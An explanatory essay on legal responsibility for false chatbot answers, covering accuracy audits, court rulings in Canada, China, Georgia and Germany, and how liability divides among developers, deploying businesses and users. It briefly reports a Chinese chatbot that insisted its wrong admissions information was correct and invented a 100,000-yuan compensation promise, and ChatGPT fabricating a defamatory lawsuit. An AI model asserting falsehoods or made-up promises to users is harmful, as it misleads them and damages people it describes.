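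The test would have to be fairly large. If an auditor checks 100 unhedged answers and finds 3 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 8.5%. With 1,000 answers and 30 errors, the plausible range narrows to roughly 2% to 4%. The auditor should keep some questions secret, since a developer could train its model on published ones. The auditor should also test the model with the same version and settings that ordinary users have.

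Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments require each company to have users' welfare and safety independently evaluated every year, and to name a person who is accountable for its response to documented concerns. Both requirements would work for accuracy too, but the evaluations would need to be more frequent, because a model that is in ChatGPT for only six months could be released and withdrawn between two yearly ones.

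OpenAI came closest to such a commitment in 2026, when it published a test of the Model Spec and, in August, updated the Spec. The update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That clarification would matter to the tenant if she asked for help with a letter that assumed a month's notice was enough. But OpenAI announced no maximum error rate with either the August update or the October one. It published scores for the test but no minimum score that a model must reach before release.

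Companies have a reason to avoid such numbers. If a developer publishes a limit of 3% and then reaches 4%, critics and lawyers can use the difference against it, while a rival that promises only to value honesty risks much less. If only careful companies publish their error rates, the public may conclude that those companies make the most errors. A developer could reduce its risk by publishing a dated measurement instead of a guarantee and stating what it will do if the next result is worse, such as raising the confidence its model needs before it answers. Requiring every large developer to publish the same measurement would remove the advantage of withholding it.

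## What have courts decided about false chatbot answers?

The tenant could ask a court to make someone repay the extra month's rent, but few users have brought cases like hers. Many lawsuits over false AI answers come from people who were falsely accused, in an answer to someone else, of embezzling money or cheating customers. They have to show that the answer damaged or threatened their reputation, while a user who relied on an answer has to show that she believed it, acted on it and lost something. The accused person may also never have seen a notice or accepted any terms.

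The best-known rulings come from tribunals and trial courts, so they don't bind courts elsewhere, and several are only preliminary.

### Two users who relied on an answer

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the date on his ticket. He bought tickets at full price and then applied for the difference. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page that set out this policy.

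Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

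Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on, causing them a loss. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether a language model wrote the answer. Rivers also said little about what reasonable care would have required. The case is therefore a better guide to who is responsible for a company's chatbot than to how careful the company has to be.

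In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim against the developer of a general assistant over a false answer. Early that year a Mr Liang had asked the company's chatbot app about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, it replied that the information was correct. It then wrote that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to that court. He sued the company for 9,999 yuan. Neither side appealed the dismissal. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, relies on the court's announcement because the judgment was not public at the time.

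The judges held that the promise of compensation bound nobody. An AI system is not a legal person in China, so it can't make a promise itself. The app was also not the company's agent or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had set it up to offer compensation. The judges added that Liang could not reasonably rely on such a promise from a system whose output is probabilistic.

They also refused to treat the app as a defective product, which could have made its maker liable without being at fault. They considered it a service, reasoning that generative AI has no standardised, stable quality that anyone could inspect and that such strict liability would hold back innovation. The point about inspection is doubtful because researchers now run many tests of accuracy and calibration, although the results vary by topic and version.

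Liang therefore had to show that the company had failed in its duty of care, which the judges divided into three parts:

- The company must review toxic, harmful and illegal content strictly. For content that is merely inaccurate, it must take effective measures to improve reliability but doesn't have to guarantee the result.
- It must tell users prominently that an AI system wrote the content and that the content may be wrong. When a professional question touches on someone's safety or property, it must also give a conspicuous warning at the right time and place.
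- It must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry, so that its service is about as reliable as the market average. Services for healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship have to meet a higher standard.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the conversation screen, and it gave evidence of several layers of safeguards. The judges thought this was enough for a service that mostly helped people write and look things up. They also stressed that Liang had suffered no actual harm. The tenant has lost a month's rent, so her claim would be harder to dismiss.

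Moffatt and Liang each received a false statement about money that a company would pay. Moffatt's came from an airline's chatbot answering a question about the airline's own fares. That chatbot was much like the narrow programs Nickel had in mind when he argued that companies can speak through machines. Liang's came from a general app during a conversation about universities. Moffatt had far better reason to believe what he read. He also had to prove only that the airline had been careless about what it told him, not that it had made him a promise.

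### A reader who did not believe the answer

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the foundation's founder was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling the foundation's money while he was its treasurer. It also made up the full text of the complaint. The founder had not sued Walters, and Walters had never been the treasurer. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which means harming someone's reputation with a false statement.

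A court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ended the case before trial on 19 May 2025. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order at length in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read OpenAI's warnings. He was on the foundation's board, and he knew the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. Within 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false.

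Walters would have lost even if Riehl had believed ChatGPT's answer. Defamation in Georgia requires at least negligence, and Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

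The judge also classed Walters as a public figure. He therefore had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters offered nothing to rebut him. Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

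Walters had anticipated the point about warnings in his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who introduces every rumour by saying it may not be true. He also argued that OpenAI must know it is spreading falsehoods, because it keeps telling people that its system makes things up.

The comparison with gossip works when listeners might believe the rumour, but Riehl didn't believe the chatbot's answer. The argument about knowledge is weaker, because a company can know that some answers are false without knowing that this one is.

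Two other American cases could test these questions on stronger facts. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in 2025, alleging that its AI models had invented accusations against him, including sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 a judge denied Google's motion to dismiss. The case can continue because the claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true, but nobody has found Google liable. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, also sued Google in 2025. It says that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, it will have the evidence of loss that Walters lacked.

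### Google's AI answers in German courts

The German claimants asked courts to order Google to stop showing false or unlawful answers (an injunction) rather than to pay them money. One of the earliest claims succeeded in Hamburg on 29 September 2025, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). An AI Overview had falsely reported harsh customer criticism of a company, and Google had ignored the company's request to remove it. The judges attributed the overview directly to Google but didn't make it liable for every error. Google had to act once the company gave specific proof that the statement was false.

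That same month, judges in Frankfurt refused surgeons an injunction against Google under competition law, though they accepted that false overviews could in principle be an abuse of Google's market power. Heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the judges saw a particular danger in false information about health.

Munich Regional Court I gave much fuller reasons on 28 May 2026 in the case of the two publishers whom Google's overviews had linked to scams (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered "Yes", listed the features of the supposed fraud and gave advice on what to do about it. Its first source was a law firm's warning that concerned another business and didn't mention the publishers.

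The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a similar overview appeared, and on 24 February Google asked them for more information.

German law lets people demand an end to an unlawful interference without proving that anyone was at fault. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has relaxed this rule for search engines, which have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. It reasoned that search engines merely help people find other people's pages, and that nobody could make sensible use of the internet without them. Google claimed the same protection for its overviews.

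The Munich judges refused to give the overview the protection that ordinary search results get. They treated it as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and headings and made a connection found in none of its sources. They also saw no need to protect overviews in the same way, since people can find their way around the internet using ordinary search results. And Google could have compared the overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

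They also saw a gap in the law. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims, so some victims would have nobody to sue if Google had to correct only obvious violations. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood in this case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

The order was an interim injunction, which a court can grant on credible evidence without a full trial. Google faced fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, which they had not shown to be false. Google announced an appeal, but Search Engine Journal reported that the company settled the case before a higher court could rule.

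Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, decided in Google's favour. A perfume company claimed that Google infringed its trademarks by showing AI answers that listed "scent twins", cheap imitations of its perfumes, and linked to their sellers. Infringement would have required Google to use the brand names in its own commercial communication and to control how they appeared, and the judges held that it did neither. In their view, Google summarised what other websites had written without steering the content, and only provided the technical means of presenting it. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the answers largely matched the ordinary search results below them.

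On 24 September 2026 a court in Aachen followed the Munich court. The claimant had been a chief physician and professor of neuroradiology until the end of June. In late August a colleague told him about the results of searching for his name with the German word for suspension. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions at length, attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that all of these involved another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google with an explanation the same day, but Google declined to act, and a lawyer's letter in September did not change its position.

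The Aachen judges could confirm the mix-up from their own court's records. According to Search Engine Journal, they said Google could have found the error by comparing the answer with its sources, or even by submitting the doctor's objections to its own AI. They issued the order urgently and without hearing Google, which can still challenge it.

### Why Walters lost and the publishers won

OpenAI escaped liability for a false accusation and Google didn't, mostly because the claimants asked for different things. Walters had to prove fault because he wanted OpenAI to pay damages. The publishers wanted Google to stop making the accusation, and German law doesn't require fault for that.

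The judges also had different readers in mind. The Georgia judge considered a person like Riehl, who knew ChatGPT's weaknesses and had inside knowledge of the subject. The Munich judges asked how a reasonable member of the public would understand an overview that anyone might see. Suppose 1,000 people read a false accusation against a firm, and 900 know enough to doubt it. A court that considers only one of those 900 will find no harm, but the firm may still lose the other 100 as customers.

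The courts also applied different law. As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice. In Munich, Google had to show that its most damaging factual claims about the publishers were true. It cited bad customer reviews, but the judges wouldn't accept anonymous reviews as proof. The publishers had also complained to Google before they sued, while Walters had never asked for a retraction.

The publishers might have lost a suit for damages in Georgia, but they could have used the unanswered complaints as evidence of negligence. To get an injunction from a German court, Walters would have needed to show that ChatGPT might repeat the accusation, and his lack of financial loss would have mattered much less. The two courts come closest to disagreeing on how much a warning should count.

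### Whose statement is it?

A company can be responsible for a false statement without being bound by it as a promise. The Hangzhou judges refused to make the company pay the 100,000 yuan, but they still examined whether it had taken enough care over accuracy. Air Canada had to pay because it was careless about information on its own website. Neither case required the judges to decide whether a machine can mean what it says, a question that philosophers such as Löhr find difficult.

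The Munich and Berlin judgments are harder to reconcile. The Munich judges said only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges said Google didn't steer the content. Both are partly true, since Google designs the system but doesn't choose each sentence. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* concludes from this conflict that the core question of liability is still wide open.

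The results are compatible, though. A newspaper that says one perfume smells like another has made a statement, but it isn't using the brand to sell its own goods. Google could likewise be the author of an overview without infringing a trademark. The Berlin answers also seem to have summarised their sources accurately, while the Munich overview made claims that its sources didn't contain.

That difference doesn't settle the matter, because the Munich judges did not rely only on invented connections. Some of the claims they banned, such as that the publishers failed to unlock digital content customers had paid for, may have come from customer reviews. The judges held that Google had adopted even these claims by putting them in its own words. By that reasoning, Google could also be liable for an overview that accurately paraphrases a false page. Courts that follow Berlin might instead treat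 such an overview as a search result and expect the victim to pursue the page's author.

The Munich judges also gave the overview less protection as free speech. They reasoned that an AI system's opinion comes from an algorithm and doesn't express anyone's conviction, so offering it is mainly a business activity. Google can therefore be held responsible for the overview without receiving a speaker's full protection. A company is responsible because it controls the system and offers it to the public, whereas free speech mainly protects people who want to express what they think, and nobody at Google held an opinion about these publishers.

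In the United States, liability may depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from many claims over content that others provide. It doesn't shield a company that creates the content, even in part. Google could use the Berlin description to argue that an overview only passes on what others have written, while its opponents could use the Munich one to argue the opposite. An assistant that invents a lawsuit without consulting any page would be harder to defend this way. Search Engine Journal reports that no American court has directly decided whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes.

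### What a notice or a link achieves

A notice that a chatbot may give false answers can matter for different reasons in different cases. In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings affected how a reader would understand the answer, because someone who expects a chatbot to make things up is less likely to take a false statement as fact. The warnings also helped to show that OpenAI had taken care. In the Hangzhou case, the company's duty included giving prominent notices, so its position would have been weaker without them.

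Goldman points out that if general disclaimers were enough to defeat defamation claims, nobody could win one against an AI company. The Georgia order doesn't necessarily go that far, because the judge relied on what Riehl knew as well as on OpenAI's warnings to him. A reader who had clicked past the same warnings and believed the accusation would have given Walters a stronger case. Experiments on standard notices suggest there are many such readers.

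The Munich judges answered Google's argument that users could check for themselves by comparing the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the correct story is inside, because many people read only the headline. The overview likewise made sense on its own and gave readers no reason to look further. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Pew's browsing records support the judges' view of how people read.

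The judges also noted that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable. They therefore didn't decide how a specific warning, such as one saying that the sources might concern a different company, would have affected the outcome. Such a warning could change what readers believe, and a developer would have a stronger defence if tests had shown that it did.

Links can even help the claimant. The first source Google linked to did not mention the publishers, which helped persuade the judges that the accusation was Google's own. Air Canada's link led to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. If the chatbot had said only that rules for bereavement fares vary and sent Moffatt to the page, he would have had no false statement to rely on.

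A notice is weakest as a defence against the people an answer describes. The tenant could at least have read that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but the doctor in Aachen had no say in what appeared beside his name. A warning to other people could protect him only if they heeded it.

### How careful does a company have to be?

The Georgia and Hangzhou judges each compared the company before them with its industry. The Georgia judge asked what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience would have done, and the Hangzhou judges asked whether the service was about as reliable as the market average. These tests are workable because they don't demand perfection and a court can hear evidence about what other companies do.

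Goldman sees a problem with industry standards. As the leading company, OpenAI in effect sets them, so it will probably always meet them, while smaller companies with fewer resources may not. Comparing a company with the industry average has a similar weakness. If five companies' assistants get 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12% of answers wrong, the company at 10% is average even if a cheap safeguard would have halved its errors.

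In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the American appeals judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. A claimant could make the same argument against an AI company that ignored a proven way to signal doubt or test citations, even if its competitors ignored it too. She would need an expert to show that the method existed when the chatbot gave the answer, worked and was affordable. Walters offered no such evidence, so the judge in his case had only OpenAI's account of its own efforts.

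A complaint changes what a company can foresee. Google may not have known that AI Mode was confusing the doctor with another man until he wrote to the company. After that, it could no longer excuse that error by saying that it couldn't predict every false answer. The Hamburg judges made notice a condition of liability. Because the publishers had complained twice, the Munich judges didn't decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, but they rejected Google's view that it had to act only when the violation was obvious.

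Acting on a complaint about an AI answer is harder than removing a web page, because the system writes a new text for each search. By the time of the Munich hearing, the original overviews had disappeared, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious business. The judges still granted the injunction, because Google had not formally promised to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims and couldn't rule out that its system would generate them again. In the Aachen case, different search terms had produced similar stories about the doctor. A company that takes such complaints seriously therefore has to block the false claim however it is worded, and check that the block works.

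A duty that begins with a complaint helps people like the doctor, who can find a false statement about themselves and ask the company to stop it. It does little for the tenant, who discovers the mistake only when her landlord demands the extra rent. An injunction is no use to her by then, so she would have to seek damages. She would need to show that the company had been careless before anyone complained, and that she had acted reasonably in trusting the answer. However, if the company ignored her complaint and the assistant gave the next tenant the same wrong notice period, that tenant could show that the company had known about the error.

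## How should responsibility be divided among developers, businesses and users?

A shopper asks a clothing retailer's support bot how long she has to return a coat she bought in a sale. It tells her 30 days, but the limit for sale items is 14. When she brings the coat back on day 20, the shop refuses to refund her $80. The retailer runs the bot under its own name, but another company developed the model behind it. The shopper, the retailer and the developer could each have done something to prevent the loss, and each can blame the other two.

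### Grounds for holding someone responsible

The most obvious way to divide responsibility is by control over whatever caused the problem. The developer controls how closely the model follows documents that a business gives it. The retailer chooses those documents and what else appears on the screen, while the shopper controls only what she does with the answer. Dividing responsibility this way requires first finding out what went wrong.

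Responsibility should also depend on what each party knows, or could find out, about the risk. The developer can learn from thousands of businesses how often its model contradicts the documents it is given. The retailer knows its refund rule and hears the complaints. Each has a duty to share this information because the other lacks it. A company that avoids finding out how often its bot is wrong shouldn't be held less responsible because it didn't know.

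In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different test, based on who could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Suppose the bot answers 100,000 refund questions a year, 1% of the answers are wrong, and half of those 1,000 errors cost a shopper $80 each. The total loss is $40,000. If every shopper spent a minute checking the refund page, their time would be worth $50,000 at $30 an hour. For $5,000 a year, the retailer could have a program display the rule word for word.

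The developer might need to spend $1 million a year to stop its model contradicting supplied documents. That is far too much for one retailer's sake, but if 1,000 businesses have the same problem, it comes to $1,000 each, and the developer can prevent the loss most cheaply. The test therefore makes developers responsible for faults that appear everywhere and deployers responsible for faults in their own material. It can also be unfair, because if the shopper could have checked the rule in two seconds, she might have to bear a loss that began with the retailer's carelessness.

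The retailer saves wages and the developer earns fees, which is also a reason for them, rather than the shopper, to pay for errors that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost. But profit doesn't show which company did something wrong. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, finds a related idea in recent Chinese rulings on generative AI, in which companies with more control and more commercial benefit are held to a higher duty.

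A user's responsibility depends on her ability to check an answer. She can be at fault for not checking only if she had something to check the answer against, could understand that material and had a reason to look.

These principles conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different questions. Control and knowledge help establish who was at fault after an error. The cost of prevention helps decide beforehand who should guard against it. Profit is a reason to make companies pay for the errors that still occur, and users' ability to check answers limits how much of the loss they can fairly be made to bear.

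### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. In the shopper's case, the people who rated the model's answers, the engineers who trained it, the retailer's web team and the manager who approved the bot can each truthfully say they played only a small part.

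When several parties share responsibility for a harm, each can still have had a large duty to prevent it. Suppose a hospital has two nurses check every bag of blood against the patient's records, and each check independently catches 90% of mistakes. Of 100 wrong bags, one check would let 10 through and two would let 1 through. If each nurse skips her check because the other will do it, all 100 get through. Each has completely failed in her duty, although neither was the only cause.

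Compensation, unlike duty, has a fixed total. The shopper lost $80 and should get $80 once, so if the retailer pays it all, the developer owes her no money. Shared causation can therefore reduce what each party pays, but it doesn't reduce each party's duty. People who say it dilutes responsibility confuse the two.

Companies can still divide the work. A retailer can't inspect a model's training, so it may reasonably rely on the developer's tests. But it should know what the developer tested, rather than assume that somebody checked whether the bot gets refund rules right.

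### One wrong refund answer, several causes

Who should answer for the shopper's loss depends partly on its cause:

| What happened | Retailer | Developer | Shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignored the correct rule | Refunds her | Repays the retailer if the fault was avoidable | Bears nothing |
| The retailer supplied last year's 30-day rule | Refunds her | Bears nothing | Bears nothing |
| The bot flatly said 30 days, and she skipped a clear link to the correct rule | Refunds all or most of the price | Depends on why the bot was wrong | Bears little or nothing |
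| The bot said that sale items have a shorter limit, and she skipped the link | Owes nothing | Bears nothing | Bears the loss |

The retailer should refund her in the first two cases because she dealt only with the retailer and can't tell the causes apart. The retailer also sets the rule and could display it word for word, so it can owe her a correct answer and not just reasonable care. It can then recover the money from the developer if the model contradicted a rule it had been given. That claim is weaker if the developer had disclosed a 1% error rate and the retailer let the model paraphrase the rule anyway.

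If the retailer supplied the old rule, the model worked as intended when it repeated that rule. The developer might have reminded the retailer to update old documents, but the retailer should know without a reminder that it has changed its own policy.

The link matters less than the wording of the bot's answer. When a bot answers without qualification, a shopper has little reason to open the link, and a retailer can predict that most people won't. The tribunal in the Air Canada case took a similar view. If a court found the shopper a little careless, it could reduce her compensation by a quarter, leaving the retailer to pay $60. But if the bot told her that sale items had a shorter limit and showed her where to find it, she had the information she needed.

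The tenant who asked a general assistant about her notice period has no separate deployer to hold responsible. The developer chose both the model and the interface, so it can't blame another company's documents or instructions. But it doesn't set notice periods and hasn't seen her lease, so it owes her reasonable care, not a guaranteed answer. If the assistant flatly stated "one month" when a quick search would have found the correct rule on an official website, the developer should answer for much of her loss. If the assistant told her to read her lease and she didn't, she should bear most of the loss.

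Suppose the shopper reads only Amharic. The retailer offers its bot in 40 languages but publishes its refund rule only in English, so she can't read the linked rule and can't be at fault for ignoring it. Because the retailer chose to offer the bot in Amharic, it should have a person check a translation of the rule, or tell Amharic speakers that the bot can't answer refund questions and give them another way to ask. A developer that advertises how well its model handles Amharic should publish an error rate for that language, because the retailer may employ nobody who can read the answers.

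### What European product law covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm even if they weren't careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people run it on their own devices or online. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction to "after 8 December". The 1985 rules still govern older products, though a substantially modified one can count as new.

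Neither the shopper nor the tenant could use this law. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. It excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without any of those harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its agent.

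For false answers, the directive matters mainly when somebody gets hurt. Suppose a pharmacy chain's bot, built on another company's model, tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose, and she ends up in hospital. The pharmacy could argue that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. The directive gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. Under the 1985 rules, the EU's highest court had already refused to treat wrong health advice in a newspaper as a defective product.

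The patient could reply that the software produced the advice when it ran, and that the directive covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution". The directive's wording doesn't settle the dispute, but her case would be stronger if she blamed the design, such as the lack of any check against a reference work, as well as the false sentence.

If a court found the bot defective, the European Parliament and Council's rules would divide liability much as the refund case suggests. A pharmacy that puts its name on the bot counts as its manufacturer, and the developer can be liable for a defective component. The patient could claim the full amount from either, and whichever paid could seek repayment from the other under national law. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the design of the pharmacy's product or from the pharmacy's instructions,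 and an outdated dosing table might well qualify.

A court could reduce the patient's compensation if she was negligent, but warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers must also allow for predictable lapses of concentration and the needs of the product's intended users. They can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would do little to help a developer who says that false answers are unavoidable, because it doesn't cover known defects that nobody could prevent. The developer would do better to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a bot that never errs.

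Patients would find it hard to prove what happened inside a model, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a product's maker refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. In Germany, which published its new law in October 2026, courts can also order disclosure from suppliers outside the lawsuit, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A patient who sued only the pharmacy could seek the developer's records, although the court wouldn't presume a defect if the developer refused. By about August, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished writing the directive into national law.

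### Duties to inform, and claims for lost money

The EU's AI Act concerns what companies must do in advance and doesn't compensate anyone. Developers of general-purpose models must give businesses that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limits. This duty began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

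For ordinary chatbots, the EU AI Act's duties towards users mainly concern transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Developers of high-risk systems must also tell deployers how accurate their systems are, but lawmakers have postponed those rules. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A retailer's refund bot isn't normally high-risk. The retailer should learn about the model's general limits, but the Act doesn't specifically entitle it to know how often the model contradicts the refund policy.

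The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have given more help to people who lose only money. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes its main tools: court orders for evidence from AI providers, a lighter burden of proof and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the AI system had caused the damage. The proposal concerned claims based on fault, so the tenant would still have had to show that somebody was careless. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its decision when members of the European Parliament called for the proposal's revival a year later.

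The product directive has similar tools, but only for the kinds of harm it covers. The withdrawal therefore matters most to people like the shopper and the tenant, who depend on national laws about contracts and carelessness. Italy has partly filled the gap. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to seek evidence, rely on a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and sue the defendant's insurer directly.

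People harmed by false information about themselves can also use data-protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI wouldn't correct it. In 2025 it complained to Norway's regulator after ChatGPT falsely said that a man had murdered two of his children. A complainant doesn't have to prove a financial loss, and a regulator can order a company to change what it does. But the law covers only information about people, so it wouldn't help someone misinformed about a refund rule or a notice period.

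Under a 2024 Utah law, a business can't defend itself against a claim under the state's consumer-protection laws by saying that generative AI made the statement. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that others share the fault. Neither rule settles how a retailer and a developer should split the cost. In 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings.

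Britain may move in the same direction as the EU. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a Law Commission proposal to apply strict product liability to software and AI systems. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the government will decide whether to legislate after the final report, expected in late 2027.

### What contracts between companies change

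After the retailer refunds the shopper, its contract with the developer may decide which company bears the cost. The contract could include indemnities, which are promises by one company to cover another's losses from certain claims. To make each company pay for the errors it controls, the developer could promise to cover refunds that the retailer pays because the model contradicted a correct rule, and the retailer could promise to cover claims that result from its own outdated documents.

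A small retailer may not have the bargaining power to get such a promise. OpenAI's Copyright Shield, an indemnity from 2023, covers copyright claims but not false answers. If the contract excludes losses from false answers, the retailer in the earlier example bears the whole $40,000 a year. The developer then has less reason to fix a fault that it could remove for $1,000 per business. It might still fix it to keep its customers, but only if they can compare how often different models make the mistake.

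Under the European Parliament and Council's directive, a contract can't reduce what a company owes an injured person, but it can affect what companies repay each other. A small software firm and the company that builds the firm's software into a product may agree that the company won't seek repayment from the firm. The directive has no matching rule for large developers, so national law determines the effect of a similar agreement in their favour.

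Reed Smith advises businesses to check their contracts for terms on indemnities, safety updates and access to information. Access could matter as much to the pharmacy as the indemnity, because without the developer's records it may be unable to show that the model failed to follow a correct dosing table.

### Where should most of the burden fall?

Wachter and colleagues would put the main duty on developers and extend it to commercial applications built on their models. They surveyed EU law and found that existing duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular sectors, professions and state institutions, and rarely to private companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Green member Kim van Sparrentak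 compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

A charger has one job, but a developer can't know every retailer's rules or foresee every use of its model. A developer that had to pay for every error might stop serving small businesses or answering medical questions. Supporters can reply by limiting the developer's liability to faults in the model, since a developer can test whether a model follows supplied documents without knowing any shop's policy.

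Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, objects that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is a reasonable point about safety rules, but it doesn't settle who will repay the tenant. The comparison with the charger doesn't settle that either, because product law wouldn't cover her loss even if AI companies had the same liability as other manufacturers.

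The case for holding deployers responsible first is that the shopper knows the retailer, and the retailer knows its own rules and chose to use a bot, perhaps in place of staff. The directive makes a similar argument about companies that put their own brand on a product, since doing so suggests that they accept responsibility for it. But a small shop may then have to pay for faults in a model it can neither inspect nor repair.

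But the shop, unlike the shopper, can still limit what the bot answers, test it, change supplier or buy insurance. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish measures that improve an answer before the user sees it, such as connecting the model to verified documents or having a person review its answers, from those that rely on the user to judge it. Deployers can often take the first kind without access to the model's internal workings. Holding deployers responsible first is fair only if developers disclose known faults and pay their share afterwards. Otherwise the shop pays for someone else's mistake instead of the shopper.

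Others put the main burden on users, as companies do when they tell users in their terms to check every answer. The best support for this view is Kubsch's argument that vigilance protects people in every product, while a safeguard protects them in only one. The view also respects adults' freedom to use imperfect tools. But checking is sometimes impossible, and in the refund example it would cost shoppers more than the errors do.

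Making users responsible for checking answers is reasonable when they have the training, the access and a professional duty to check. Lawyers, for example, have accepted that job, and Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have punished those who didn't do it. A shopper returning a coat is not in that position, and a retailer that wants her to read the refund rule can put it in the answer.
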